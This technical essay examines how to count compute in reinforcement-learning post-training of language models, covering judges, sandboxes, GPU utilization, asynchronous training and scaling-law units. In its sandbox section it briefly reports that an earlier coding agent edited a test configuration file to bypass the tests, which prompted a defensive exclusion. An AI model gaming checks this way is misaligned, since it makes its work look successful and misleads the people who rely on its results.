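Programs graded answers to the roughly 88,000 math, coding, science and logic prompts. DeepSeek trained one reward model for the 66,000 helpfulness prompts and another for the 12,000 harmlessness prompts. The first RL stage used only prompts that programs could check, so an estimate for R1 needs a reward-model term only for the later training that used helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. For those prompts, a reward model of the policy's size would add 2N FLOP per token, the same as the reference model, because each processes the rollout once.

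DeepSeek also used its V3 model as a judge, giving it the correct answer and asking for an analysis and a verdict. But it used the verdicts to select examples for supervised fine-tuning between the RL stages, so the judge's compute belongs to data preparation.

### How much hardware graders get

In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems with a reward that added a judge's score to an answer check. They allowed up to 2,000 tokens for the prompt, 15,000 for the policy's response and 20,000 for the judge's. In one setup, they gave generation, grading and training separate GPUs and tuned the split for speed. The table compares that split with the ratio of operations the formula gives if every text reaches its token limit.

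| Policy's parameters | Judge's active parameters | Grading FLOP ÷ generation FLOP | GPUs for generation | GPUs for grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 billion | 3 billion | 0.23 | 16 | 16 |
| 72 billion | 10 billion | 0.34 | 32 | 32 |

Grading got as many GPUs as generation in all four cases, even though the ratio of operations varied by a factor of more than 60. This may be partly because real responses were shorter than the limits, and because the larger models need GPUs in blocks of four or eight, so the split can only be adjusted in large steps. More generally, memory often limits the speed of generation more than arithmetic does, so a judge that needs fewer operations isn't necessarily faster.

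Zhao and colleagues then built a system that moves GPUs between the three jobs as the workload changes. It processed 1.5 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as the setup with fixed groups of GPUs. A run on the new system would use about the same number of operations but fewer GPU-hours.

Graders can also leave most of their hardware idle. *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that supports training of Xiaomi's MiMo models. One of its workloads runs dozens of teacher models on hundreds of GPUs to provide the reward for a single RL task. Each teacher only computes the probability of each token in the rollout and generates no text. In measurements of 12 teachers, the GPUs' processing units were active less than 3% of the time on average. Converting those GPU-hours to FLOP at a typical training utilization of 30% would overstate the operations by a factor of ten or more.

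Most of this waste is avoidable. When Xiao and colleagues let ten graders share a pool of GPUs, they got the same response time with 29% of the hardware. For a search task, they ran five copies of the judge, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, each on eight GPUs, for a total of 40 GPUs compared with up to 384 in the training cluster.

### Sandboxes, tools and simulated users

The environment for a math problem can be a short script. A coding agent needs a sandbox, which is an isolated container or small virtual machine that holds a code repository and the tools to work on it. In Amazon's system, the policy runs commands and edits files in one sandbox. When the policy stops, the trainer extracts the changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The trainer excludes changes to the test configuration because an earlier agent used a configuration file to bypass the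 tests.

The number of sandboxes can be very large. Yan and colleagues report using 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, for 122 training runs of a model with only about 3 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's own platform, reports that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

Yan and colleagues measured a median sandbox startup time of 4.1 seconds when the server already had the software image for the task, and 17.4 seconds when it had to download the image. Startup can take far longer under heavy load. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes took an hour to start, a delay they later traced to a limit on their account with the provider.

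One way to reduce waiting is to start sandboxes in advance. Amazon's team did this for grading and cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But reserved CPU-hours rose to 2.46 times the previous total, mostly because prepared sandboxes sat idle, and three pairs of training runs showed no clear speedup after the first step.

Sandboxes also sit idle while the policy writes. In Yan and colleagues' samples, this idle time took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Xiao and colleagues' coding environments were busier, with tool calls and grading taking 47% of the time. Sandbox use can also change within a run. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the number of tool calls per rollout grew from 20 to 51, so a measurement from the first few steps would have been much too low for the rest of the run.

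Some environments contain other models, such as a language model that plays the customer in a simulated customer-service task. The grading formula also works for this model, with R as the number of tokens it reads over the conversation and W as the number it writes. The customer model normally reads the policy's messages but not its reasoning, so it should use less compute than a judge of the same size that reads everything.

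Other tools run on someone else's hardware. Xiao and colleagues' search agents call Google Search and a service that extracts text from PDFs, both of which have quotas. If a tool is a closed model that the developer pays for by the token, perhaps only its owner knows M, and the best available record is a token count or a bill. Failed calls can also waste the policy's own compute. In Xiao and colleagues' baseline system, outside services often failed and ruined rollouts that the policy had already spent compute on.

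### How to count CPU work

A FLOP total can't measure CPU work such as compiling a program, searching files or running a web server. These tasks consist mostly of integer operations, memory access and waiting, so their floating-point operation count would be close to zero however many servers they occupied.

A developer could report CPU-hours instead. These are a physical quantity, but reserved hours are a poor measure of the work done. In a sample of 198 of Amazon's sandboxes, average CPU use was 10.5% of the amount reserved. Starting sandboxes early also raises the reserved hours without adding useful work. The scarce resource may also be memory rather than CPUs. *VenusRL* (2026) points out that sandboxes can share CPUs and run more slowly, whereas a server that runs out of memory can't start more sandboxes. One type of server at Amazon has enough CPUs for 46 standard sandboxes but enough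 memory for only 21.

CPU and GPU use can be compared by cost. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in three production campaigns. They used list prices of $160.65 an hour for eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and $4.75 an hour for a server with 96 virtual CPUs and 192 gigabytes of memory. The campaigns used 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, and each sandbox reserved two virtual CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory. If charged by CPU, a sandbox costs about 10 cents an hour, and the total is 1.6–1.8% of the GPU cost. If charged by memory, it costs about 20 cents an hour, and the total is 3.3–3.7%. Repeated tests and evaluation widen the range slightly.

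So the choice of accounting rule alone changes the answer by a factor of two. A cost figure also depends on prices, which vary between buyers and over time, and it doesn't show how much hardware the developer used. Amazon's percentage may not apply elsewhere. A larger policy would probably need more GPU time per hour of sandbox time, which would reduce the sandboxes' share, while environments with a full desktop or several servers would increase it.

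Power is another common measure, and it includes what idle hardware draws. But it has to be measured at the server and then divided among the jobs that share that server. It also leaves out work done by outside services unless their owners publish figures.

The last option is to leave CPUs out. This keeps the total comparable with pretraining and omits a cost equal to only 2–4% of the GPU cost, but it hides a cause of GPU idleness. Xiao and colleagues made the steps of a coding task 1.4 times as fast without adding hardware, mainly by letting rollouts share CPUs more efficiently. Two runs can therefore have the same FLOP count but different GPU-hours because of their CPUs, which neither figure includes.

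The most informative report would list GPU operations and reserved CPU-hours separately and give the CPU cost as a percentage of the GPU cost. Leaving out CPUs is defensible if the omission is disclosed, but leaving out judges is harder to justify because they run on the same kind of hardware as the policy and do the same kind of arithmetic.

### Reward-model training and task preparation

The compute used for grading and environments grows with the number of rollouts, so it belongs in the RL total. Other work happens before the run, and several runs can use its results. It seems best to list the compute for this work separately, so that readers can choose whether to include it.

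Training a conventional reward model takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, as in pretraining, but uses far less text. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model for one pass over ranked responses of up to 8,192 tokens. If there were 66,000 pairs of maximum-length responses, they would total 1.08 billion tokens. If the reward model also had 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, training would take 6 × 37 billion × 1.08 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of V3's pretraining compute.

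Judges vary more in how much training compute they add. A developer who uses an existing model as a judge uses no compute to train it. The model's pretraining shouldn't count toward the run, because it would then be counted again in every run that used the judge. But some developers train their judges with RL, which requires its own rollouts and updates, so the formula from the previous section applies to the judge too. Process reward models can also take a lot of compute to prepare because they need a label for every step. One way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from there several times and measure how often it succeeds. If a solution has ten steps of equal length and the model makes eight attempts after each step, labeling it takes as much generation as writing 36 complete solutions.

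Generating tasks often takes little compute by comparison. For R1's coding data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that produce test cases. Even at 10,000 tokens per problem, this would generate only as much text as 7,655 rollouts of that length. DeepSeek then ran the tests on known correct and incorrect solutions, which is CPU work, and kept the tests that distinguished the two.

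Selecting tasks can take much more compute. Patel and AJ note that the problems in Qwen's small RL dataset had to be difficult but still within the model's ability, and that finding them takes a lot of inference. Suppose a developer keeps one candidate in 50 and needs eight attempts to judge the difficulty of each. A final set of 4,000 problems then requires 1.6 million attempts. At 2N FLOP per token, these use about as much compute as four training passes over the final set, with 16 rollouts per problem and 12N FLOP per token. If the policy itself makes the attempts, as in the math experiments by Sudalairaj and colleagues, the developer has to repeat some of this work as the policy improves, and the compute used for selection becomes hard to separate from that of the training run.

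Checking whether a task works takes little compute if no model is involved. Before training, Amazon's system confirms that the known solution passes the tests and that an empty change fails them, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. This check is useful even on established datasets. In two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, the empty change passed, so a policy could have received full reward without changing any code.

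Budgets for environments are a poor guide to any of these quantities. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Developers also pay people to create tasks, and Patel and AJ describe labs recruiting scientists with doctorates to write questions and grading rubrics. An outsider who doesn't know how a budget is split between people and computers can't convert it to FLOP.

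## GPU-hours, idle hardware and discarded work

GPU-hours are easier to convert to FLOP than a budget is, and for pretraining the result can be quite accurate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives all the necessary numbers. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, which is 3.23 million GPU-hours. The report puts each GPU's 16-bit peak at 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, and utilization averaged 18% while the software was executing training steps. Only 77% of the time went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest went into crashes, restarts, repeated steps and other uses of the cluster. The conversion is therefore

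3.23 million × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 6ND rule gave 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8% less. An estimate from GPU-hours alone, assuming 30% utilization, would have been 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much.

RL makes it harder to convert GPU-hours to FLOPs. Chips that generate text use little of their arithmetic capacity, and they often sit idle until a few long rollouts finish. The generator and the trainer also wait for each other, and the system discards some of the text it generates. Reflection gives no utilization figure for Beam's RL stage.

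### Memory bandwidth

Because memory usually limits the speed of generation, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an equation that shows how much:

compute utilization = bandwidth utilization × (operations the workload needs per byte read ÷ operations the chip can perform per byte read)

In its example, a model generates 64 responses at once on an H20. This takes about 11 operations per byte read from memory, and the chip can perform 74. If the chip reads memory at 80% of its top speed, compute utilization is therefore 12%. An H100 can perform about 300 operations per byte, so the same workload would use about 3% of its arithmetic capacity. Measuring only FLOP could therefore make a chip look idle when it is running almost as fast as its memory allows.

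### Synchronous training

In synchronous training, the generator finishes a whole batch of rollouts, the trainer updates the policy, and the generator starts the next batch with the new weights. Every rollout comes from the current policy, as the basic algorithms assume, but the trainer cannot start its update until the last rollout is done.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a talk about their work at Applied Compute, Garg and Li (2025) describe a test that generated 32 responses to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the responses finished within 40 seconds, but the last 1% took another 80 seconds. So for two-thirds of the time, the hardware was working on at most 13 of the 1,280 responses.

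Adding GPUs without enlarging the batch raises GPU-hours and barely speeds up the training step. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one H100 generated text with a 7-billion-parameter model, its output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128. Doubling the number of GPUs for the same batch halves the rollouts on each one, so each GPU generates text less efficiently.

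*RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took about 70% of each step in synchronous runs training a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800 GPUs. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports nearly the same share. In the RollPacker measurements, activity in the GPUs' processing units peaked near 80% early in generation and fell to zero as the short rollouts finished. This measure counts units as active when they have work assigned, even if they are mostly waiting for data from memory, so it differs from FLOP utilization.

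*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the GPU-hours of four synchronous setups in which the same GPUs alternated between generation and training. Waiting for the last rollouts took 13–30% of the GPU-hours, generating with half-empty batches wasted another 2.5–10%, and switching between generation and training took up to 3.6%. The remaining 57–83% is the time a perfect schedule would have needed. This standard is generous because it assumes that the updates already ran at full speed and compares generation only with what a GPU achieves on a full batch.

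The waste is larger if the trainer has its own GPUs, which sit idle during generation. For *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding tasks with four B200 GPUs for generation and four for training. Generation and grading took 650 seconds per step, and training then took 646 seconds, so each half of the hardware was idle about half the time. They cite another system in which the idle fraction reached 81%.

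Some of this waiting is avoidable even if every rollout has to come from the current policy. The trainer can't change the weights until all the rollouts are finished, but it can start calculating gradients earlier. Jacob and colleagues' system uses GPUs that have run out of rollouts to calculate gradients for completed groups, and moves the remaining rollouts onto fewer GPUs to keep their batches fuller. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the ordinary setup.

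Kang and colleagues don't even wait for the group. The advantages depend on the group's average reward μ and standard deviation σ, which are unknown until the last grade arrives. So the trainer keeps two running sums, one of the rollouts' gradients Hᵢ multiplied by their rewards rᵢ and one of the plain gradients, and combines them at the end. For a group of m rollouts,

group gradient = (Σ rᵢHᵢ − μ Σ Hᵢ) ÷ (m × σ)

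(In practice, the divisor includes a tiny constant so that it is never zero.) The result is the same as if the trainer had waited, but each step took 688 seconds, 1.91 times as fast as before. The method uses more FLOP in systems that would otherwise drop uniform groups, because the trainer has already calculated most of a group's gradients by the time the group turns out to be uniform.

### Asynchronous training

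Asynchronous training lets generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs. In PipelineRL, the generator replaces each finished rollout with a new one, so its batch stays full. After every update, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator, which pauses briefly to load them and then continues its unfinished rollouts. The beginning of a long rollout can therefore come from an older policy than its end. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as the de facto standard in open-source RL.

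Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 math problems with 128 H100s, using 48 for generation and 80 for training. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with a conventional synchronous setup that generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at a time. The comparison is partly an estimate, because they calculated the conventional setup's speed from measurements on fewer GPUs. Other estimates of the gain vary widely. Garg and Li estimated a 60% gain from a simulation, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, attributes a speedup of up to four times on the same hardware to updates during generation. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the synchronous setup was.

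Both halves of an asynchronous system are fully busy only if they work at the same rate. Garg and Li write this condition as

trainer GPUs × tokens per second on each ≈ generator GPUs × rollouts in progress on each ÷ seconds per token

If a trainer GPU can process 4,000 tokens per second and a generator GPU generates 1,000, the system needs four generator GPUs for each trainer GPU. With fewer, the trainer sits idle some of the time, and with more, finished rollouts accumulate and become stale before the trainer processes them.

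The right ratio of generator to trainer GPUs changes during a run as rollouts get longer and the task mix changes. Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 generator GPUs per trainer GPU for Beam and resized the trainer several times. Generation therefore took about 80% of the hardware, though it would account for less than half of the FLOP in most setups. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a system that lends some generator GPUs to the trainer when enough rollouts are ready and returns them after the update. *PlexRL* (2026) instead lets two RL jobs share one set of trainer GPUs, so one job can train while the other generates.

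Old rollouts are a problem because an earlier policy generated them. When a rollout finishes, the age of its first tokens, measured in updates, is roughly the rollout's generation time divided by the time between updates. If a rollout takes half an hour and the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, the first tokens are about six updates old.

Developers usually set a maximum age for rollouts, which brings back some of the waste that asynchronous training was meant to remove. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards rollouts more than one update old and makes the trainer wait if the right batch isn't ready. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 16 updates in two of their runs. A looser limit keeps the hardware busier but can make each rollout less useful. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary asynchronous training with rollouts one update old ran almost exactly as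 fast as their own method. But after 128 GPU-hours, the models it trained scored 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower on coding benchmarks, a difference that neither FLOP nor GPU-hours would show.

*History Rhymes* (2025) also counts recomputing the generator's cache after weight updates as waste in asynchronous systems. Motif 3 and Olmo 3 avoid this by keeping the old cache. Beam's generator kept the old cache until the end of the current turn, then reprocessed the whole context with the new weights. Although more than 94% of the input came from the cache, for much of the run the generator still processed more uncached input tokens than it wrote. An estimate based only on tokens written would leave out this work.

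### Saving unfinished rollouts

Another way to deal with long rollouts is to stop them, save them and finish them in a later batch. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the open-source framework slime did this whenever a batch was full or new weights arrived.

Slime deleted the caches of stopped rollouts, so the generator had to process the saved text again when it resumed. For a rollout stopped after 20,000 tokens, this takes another 20,000 token passes, or 40,000N FLOP. Discarding the rollout and starting over would take just as many extra operations, but the generator can process saved text all at once, which is much faster than generating it again. Saving rollouts this way therefore reduces GPU-hours but leaves the FLOP count almost unchanged.

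A saved coding rollout also needs its sandbox, with all the files the policy has edited so far. If the sandbox fails before the rollout resumes, the work is lost. Even if it survives, the new policy has to continue from an older policy's edits, which Chen and colleagues suspect contributed to their low success rate.

RollPacker starts more rollouts than it needs, trains on those that finish first and collects the long ones in a later batch. Training eventually covers every problem, but Jacob and colleagues object that the method changes which rollouts the policy learns from at each step.

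### Four runs measured by SemiAnalysis

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published measurements from four RL runs on coding tasks. The runs used open-weight models and open-source frameworks.

| Model | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Maximum length in tokens | Time the trainer waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 64 | 192 | 32,000 | 30% |
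| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 64,000 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 32, later 48 | 24 | 128,000 | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version, with saved rollouts | 32 | 64 | 32,000 | 60% |

In the first run, the generator had three times as many GPUs as the trainer but still couldn't keep up. The trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second while working, but the generator delivered only 1.95, so the trainer spent 30% of its time waiting. The trainer's utilization was 10.5%. It is unclear from the article whether this figure includes the waiting time. If it doesn't, utilization over all the trainer's reserved hours was about 7%.

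The rollouts varied so much in length that the system started more than it needed. Once it had 512, it dropped the unfinished and failed ones, which made up 60% of all the rollouts it had started. This is a share of rollouts, so an estimate can't simply use it as the discard fraction d, which counts tokens. Some of the discarded rollouts may have barely begun, but they probably also included the ones that had been running longest.

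These figures give a rough estimate of utilization across the whole system. At 10.5% utilization, the 64 trainer GPUs did as much arithmetic as 6.7 GPUs at full speed. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so generating the rollouts that reached the trainer took the equivalent of 2.2 GPUs. If the discarded rollouts contained 60% of the tokens, generating all the rollouts took the equivalent of 5.6. Assuming all 256 GPUs were H200s, overall utilization was (6.7 + 5.6) ÷ 256, or about 5%, and 3.5% excluding the discarded rollouts.

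In the GLM-5 run, the system filtered out the groups of rollouts for problems that the policy always solved, which averaged 55% of the problems. The trainer could process rollouts about five times as fast as the generator delivered usable ones. If all the problems had been useful and had taken equally long, the generator would have delivered about 2.2 times as many usable rollouts, and the share of time the trainer spent waiting would have fallen from 74% to a little over 40%. That share would still have been high, probably because the GPUs were split evenly between generation and training. Reflection gave generation four to five times as many GPUs as training.

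The third run had the longest rollouts. Between 3% and 8% of them reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, and one straggler took about two hours. The developers ran more rollouts at once to raise output, until sandbox failures stopped them. In the fourth run, which saved unfinished rollouts, the trainer still waited 60% of the time.

Large developers can probably do better than this, because they can tune a system for weeks before a long run, while these were experiments with public software. But even a well-run system loses work. During one of Beam's RL runs, a fault took down several racks of GPUs and destroyed about 7% of the groups in a batch.

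### Choosing a utilization figure

Suppose a developer reports that an RL run took 1 million H200-hours and gives no other details. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses an H200 peak of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, so the hardware could have performed

1 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilization, 3.6 × 10²³ at 10%, and 1.8 × 10²³ at 5%. An outsider who assumes 30% when the real figure is between 5% and 10% will overestimate the compute by a factor of three to six.

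The 30% figure is plausible for supervised fine-tuning, where the text already exists, and the same report measured 31–32.5% on H200s during that stage. Applying it to hardware that spends most of its time generating or waiting is a mistake.

The 5% figure also doesn't apply to every RL run. In Kang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the trainer reached 24% utilization with synchronous training and 45% with asynchronous training. These figures include waiting time but exclude the four GPUs that generated rollouts. If generation took a third as many operations as the updates, utilization across all eight GPUs was about 16% with synchronous training and 30% with asynchronous training. The system was small, its trainer and generator were well matched, and the generator probably read a lot of tool output, which a GPU processes much more efficiently than it generates new text.

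Trainer utilization also depends on the model. With GLM-4.7-Flash, which has only about 3 billion active parameters, it was 12% in the synchronous version and 20% in the asynchronous one, because the updates took so little time that the trainer mostly waited for rollouts.

So utilization across a whole system plausibly ranges from about 5% to 30%. An outsider has to check which GPUs a published figure covers before using it. A developer's total usually includes the generator's GPUs, and multiplying that total by the trainer's utilization can give a wrong answer, which in SemiAnalysis's first run would have been double the correct one.

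Precision raises a similar problem. In that run, the generator used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit, and an H200's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit. A GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second is at 5% of its 16-bit peak or 2.5% of its 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right number of operations when used with the matching peak, but using 2.5% with the 16-bit peak would halve the result. It's simplest to measure everything against the 16-bit peak, as the estimate of 5% for the whole system does.

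### FLOP or GPU-hours?

With such low utilization, the choice of unit can change how important RL looks. Suppose a developer uses 1 million GPU-hours for pretraining at 40% utilization and another million for RL at 8%, on the same kind of chip. RL took half of the GPU-hours but only 17% of the FLOP, so someone who saw only the combined FLOP total might conclude that RL was a minor addition. As RL uses a larger share of GPU time, a FLOP total becomes a worse guide to how the hardware was used.

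The argument for measuring compute in FLOP rather than GPU-hours is that GPU-hours depend on how efficient the developer's software is. Kang and colleagues' synchronous setup needed 233.5 GPU-hours to score 74% on SWE-bench Verified with three attempts per problem, while their improved version needed 121.3. Both make mathematically equivalent updates, so the FLOP should be nearly the same. But if compute were measured in GPU-hours, a developer using the synchronous setup would appear to have done almost twice as much RL.

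GPU-hours on different chips aren't comparable either. Based on the peaks given above, an hour on one of Beam's GB300s provides more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an hour on an H200. PlexRL measures efficiency in GPU-hours per completed training step, which works well for comparing systems on one cluster but would be a poor way to compare two models from different companies.

Some techniques move FLOP and GPU-hours in opposite directions. Speculative decoding, for example, adds operations but reduces GPU-hours, so a comparison by FLOP would make the faster system appear to use more compute.

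One reply to the complaint about FLOP is that low utilization may not last, because developers can have the generator work on more rollouts at once. The earlier figure of about 300 simultaneous rollouts on an H100 applies to a model that uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more, because each token goes to only a few experts, so only a fraction of the rollouts use any given expert's weights. Beam has 21 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so a model like it would need roughly 6,000 simultaneous rollouts.

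This is possible. If each rollout needs 1.7 gigabytes of cache, as in the earlier example, 6,000 rollouts need about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of around 130 H100s. Reflection had up to 8,576 GPUs available for generation.

But larger batches only make reading the weights more efficient, because each rollout still has its own cache to read. Piché and colleagues note that output should in theory peak at several thousand simultaneous rollouts, but each rollout can then become too slow, or the caches may not fit in memory. Slower rollouts are also older when they reach the trainer, so a strict age limit would discard more of them. Better batching can probably narrow the gap with pretraining, but it seems unlikely to close it while rollouts are long and vary so much in length.

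For now, developers should publish FLOP for comparing models, and GPU-hours, with the type of chip, for showing how much hardware each stage took. Separate GPU-hours for the generator and trainer would also help. Readers could then calculate utilization and use it to check the figures. If utilization came out above 40% for a run with long rollouts, the developer probably left out the generator's GPUs.

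## What scaling studies mean by RL compute

Researchers who study how performance grows with RL compute have not agreed on a unit for it. They fit equations called scaling laws to smaller training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes pretraining laws as highly standardized. They relate the model's prediction error on unseen text to compute, which researchers calculate as 6ND. RL laws are "much messier and bespoke", in their form and in what they measure. A horizontal axis labeled "compute" can show GPU-hours, rollouts, the FLOP for updates alone, or the FLOP for generation and updates.

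### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, in most runs with 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and recorded the average pass rate over 16 attempts. They then fitted this curve:

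R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. The other three parameters describe the shape of the curve:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches with unlimited RL.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the efficiency exponent, which sets how steeply the curve rises. At twice the midpoint, the model has made 67% of its gain if B is 1 and 80% if B is 2.

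This curve is a sigmoid (S-shaped) when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It describes one model, one training method and one set of problems, so changing any of them requires a new fit.

For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, skipping the first 1,500. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the measurements followed it closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it had a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When they skipped the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

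This is good evidence that the sigmoid predicts the right ceiling, but the test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. The fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and exponent of 1.70 put the model at 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the extrapolation covered only the flat end of the curve.

The curve is most useful for comparing training methods, because some changes raise the ceiling and others only help the model reach it sooner. Using 32-bit numbers in the output layer raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61. In slides for a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues warn that training for longer cannot fix a method with a low ceiling.

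A method with a higher ceiling can look worse for a long time. Raising the limit on response length from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the run with the shorter limit had made 97% of its total gain, while the run with the longer limit had made 66%. Assuming both runs started at a pass rate of 0.3, their curves would cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours.

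Some of these results depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as an older asynchronous method in fewer GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues attribute this to less idle time, and also suggest that PipelineRL's rollouts come from more recent versions of the policy. Idle chips perform no operations, so the first advantage would disappear if compute were measured in FLOP, but the second would remain.

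### Counting rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between larger batches and more steps. They defined compute as the number of rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × steps

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of math problems, one easy and one hard. Before training, the model solved the easy problems 30–60% of the time and the hard ones at most about 6% of the time. They varied the number of problems per batch from 32 to 1,024 and the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 2,048, within limits on the total batch size, to find the settings that gave the highest pass rate at each compute budget.

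The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. With 32 problems per batch, it leveled off at 512 for easy problems and at a lower number for hard ones. On easy problems, more rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, so all four of four attempts succeeded more often. On hard problems, they mainly helped the model find rare solutions, so at least one of four attempts succeeded more often. The number of problems per batch mattered less, as long as training stayed stable.

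Cheng and colleagues chose rollouts as their unit of compute because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate during training. The unit is convenient for planning a run because a researcher sets all three factors in their formula. But a rollout of 500 tokens counts the same as one of 8,000, and a rollout from a small model counts the same as one from a large model. Cheng and colleagues repeated some experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the same number of rollouts of the same length, the Llama model needs about twice as many FLOP.

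The best group size was refitted against total generated tokens to check whether the choice of unit affected the result. It still rose and then leveled off, but the rise was less steep because the models that had used more compute tended to write longer responses.

The choice of unit can also change the shape of a curve of performance against compute. If every rollout takes the same amount of compute, switching from rollouts to tokens or FLOP multiplies C and C_mid by the same factor and doesn't change the exponent B. If rollouts get longer during training, B changes too. For example, if total tokens grow as the number of rollouts to the power of 1.2, an exponent of 1.9 measured in rollouts becomes about 1.6 measured in tokens. The ceiling is the same in every unit because the unit affects only the horizontal axis. Ceilings from different papers still aren't comparable, since each is a pass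 rate on that paper's own test problems.

Studies can disagree for reasons other than the units they use for compute. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of rollouts per step fixed, and found little effect. Cheng and colleagues found a clear benefit from larger groups on easy problems, even with a fixed batch size. Converting GPU-hours to rollouts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the number of rollouts per step was constant in both comparisons. It is more likely that the results differ because Cheng and colleagues tested much larger groups and batches.

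### Counting only the updates

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports compute in FLOP but leaves out generation, the parameters of the embedding (the table that converts tokens into vectors), and the reference model, although its runs used a penalty that requires one. Including generation and the reference model would raise the count from 6 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token, so the published figures cover about 60% of the larger count.

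The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, and tested them on 500 others. It relates the share of test problems that the model fails, L, to compute:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

Here k is the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters, and E sets the height of its line. Efficiency rises with model size toward a limit, K_max, and reaches half the limit at N₀ parameters. One fit for the base models gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. By that fit, ten times as much RL compute reduces failures by about 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 72-billion-parameter one. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the slope of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the equations also fitted Llama 3 models.

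Leaving these operations out of the count hardly affects the findings. Multiplying every value of C by 10/6 shifts all the lines sideways by the same distance without changing their slopes. The omission matters when someone compares these curves with those of a study that also counts generation.

The choice of axis mattered more in the study's comparison of group sizes, which used 7-billion-parameter models and groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Plotted against the number of distinct problems used, groups of 32 gave the best results. Plotted against FLOP, smaller groups were better at low budgets and larger ones at high budgets. Both plots show the same runs, but only the FLOP plot accounts for the fact that a problem with 32 rollouts takes about eight times as much compute as one with 4. The FLOP result agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the best group size grows with the budget.

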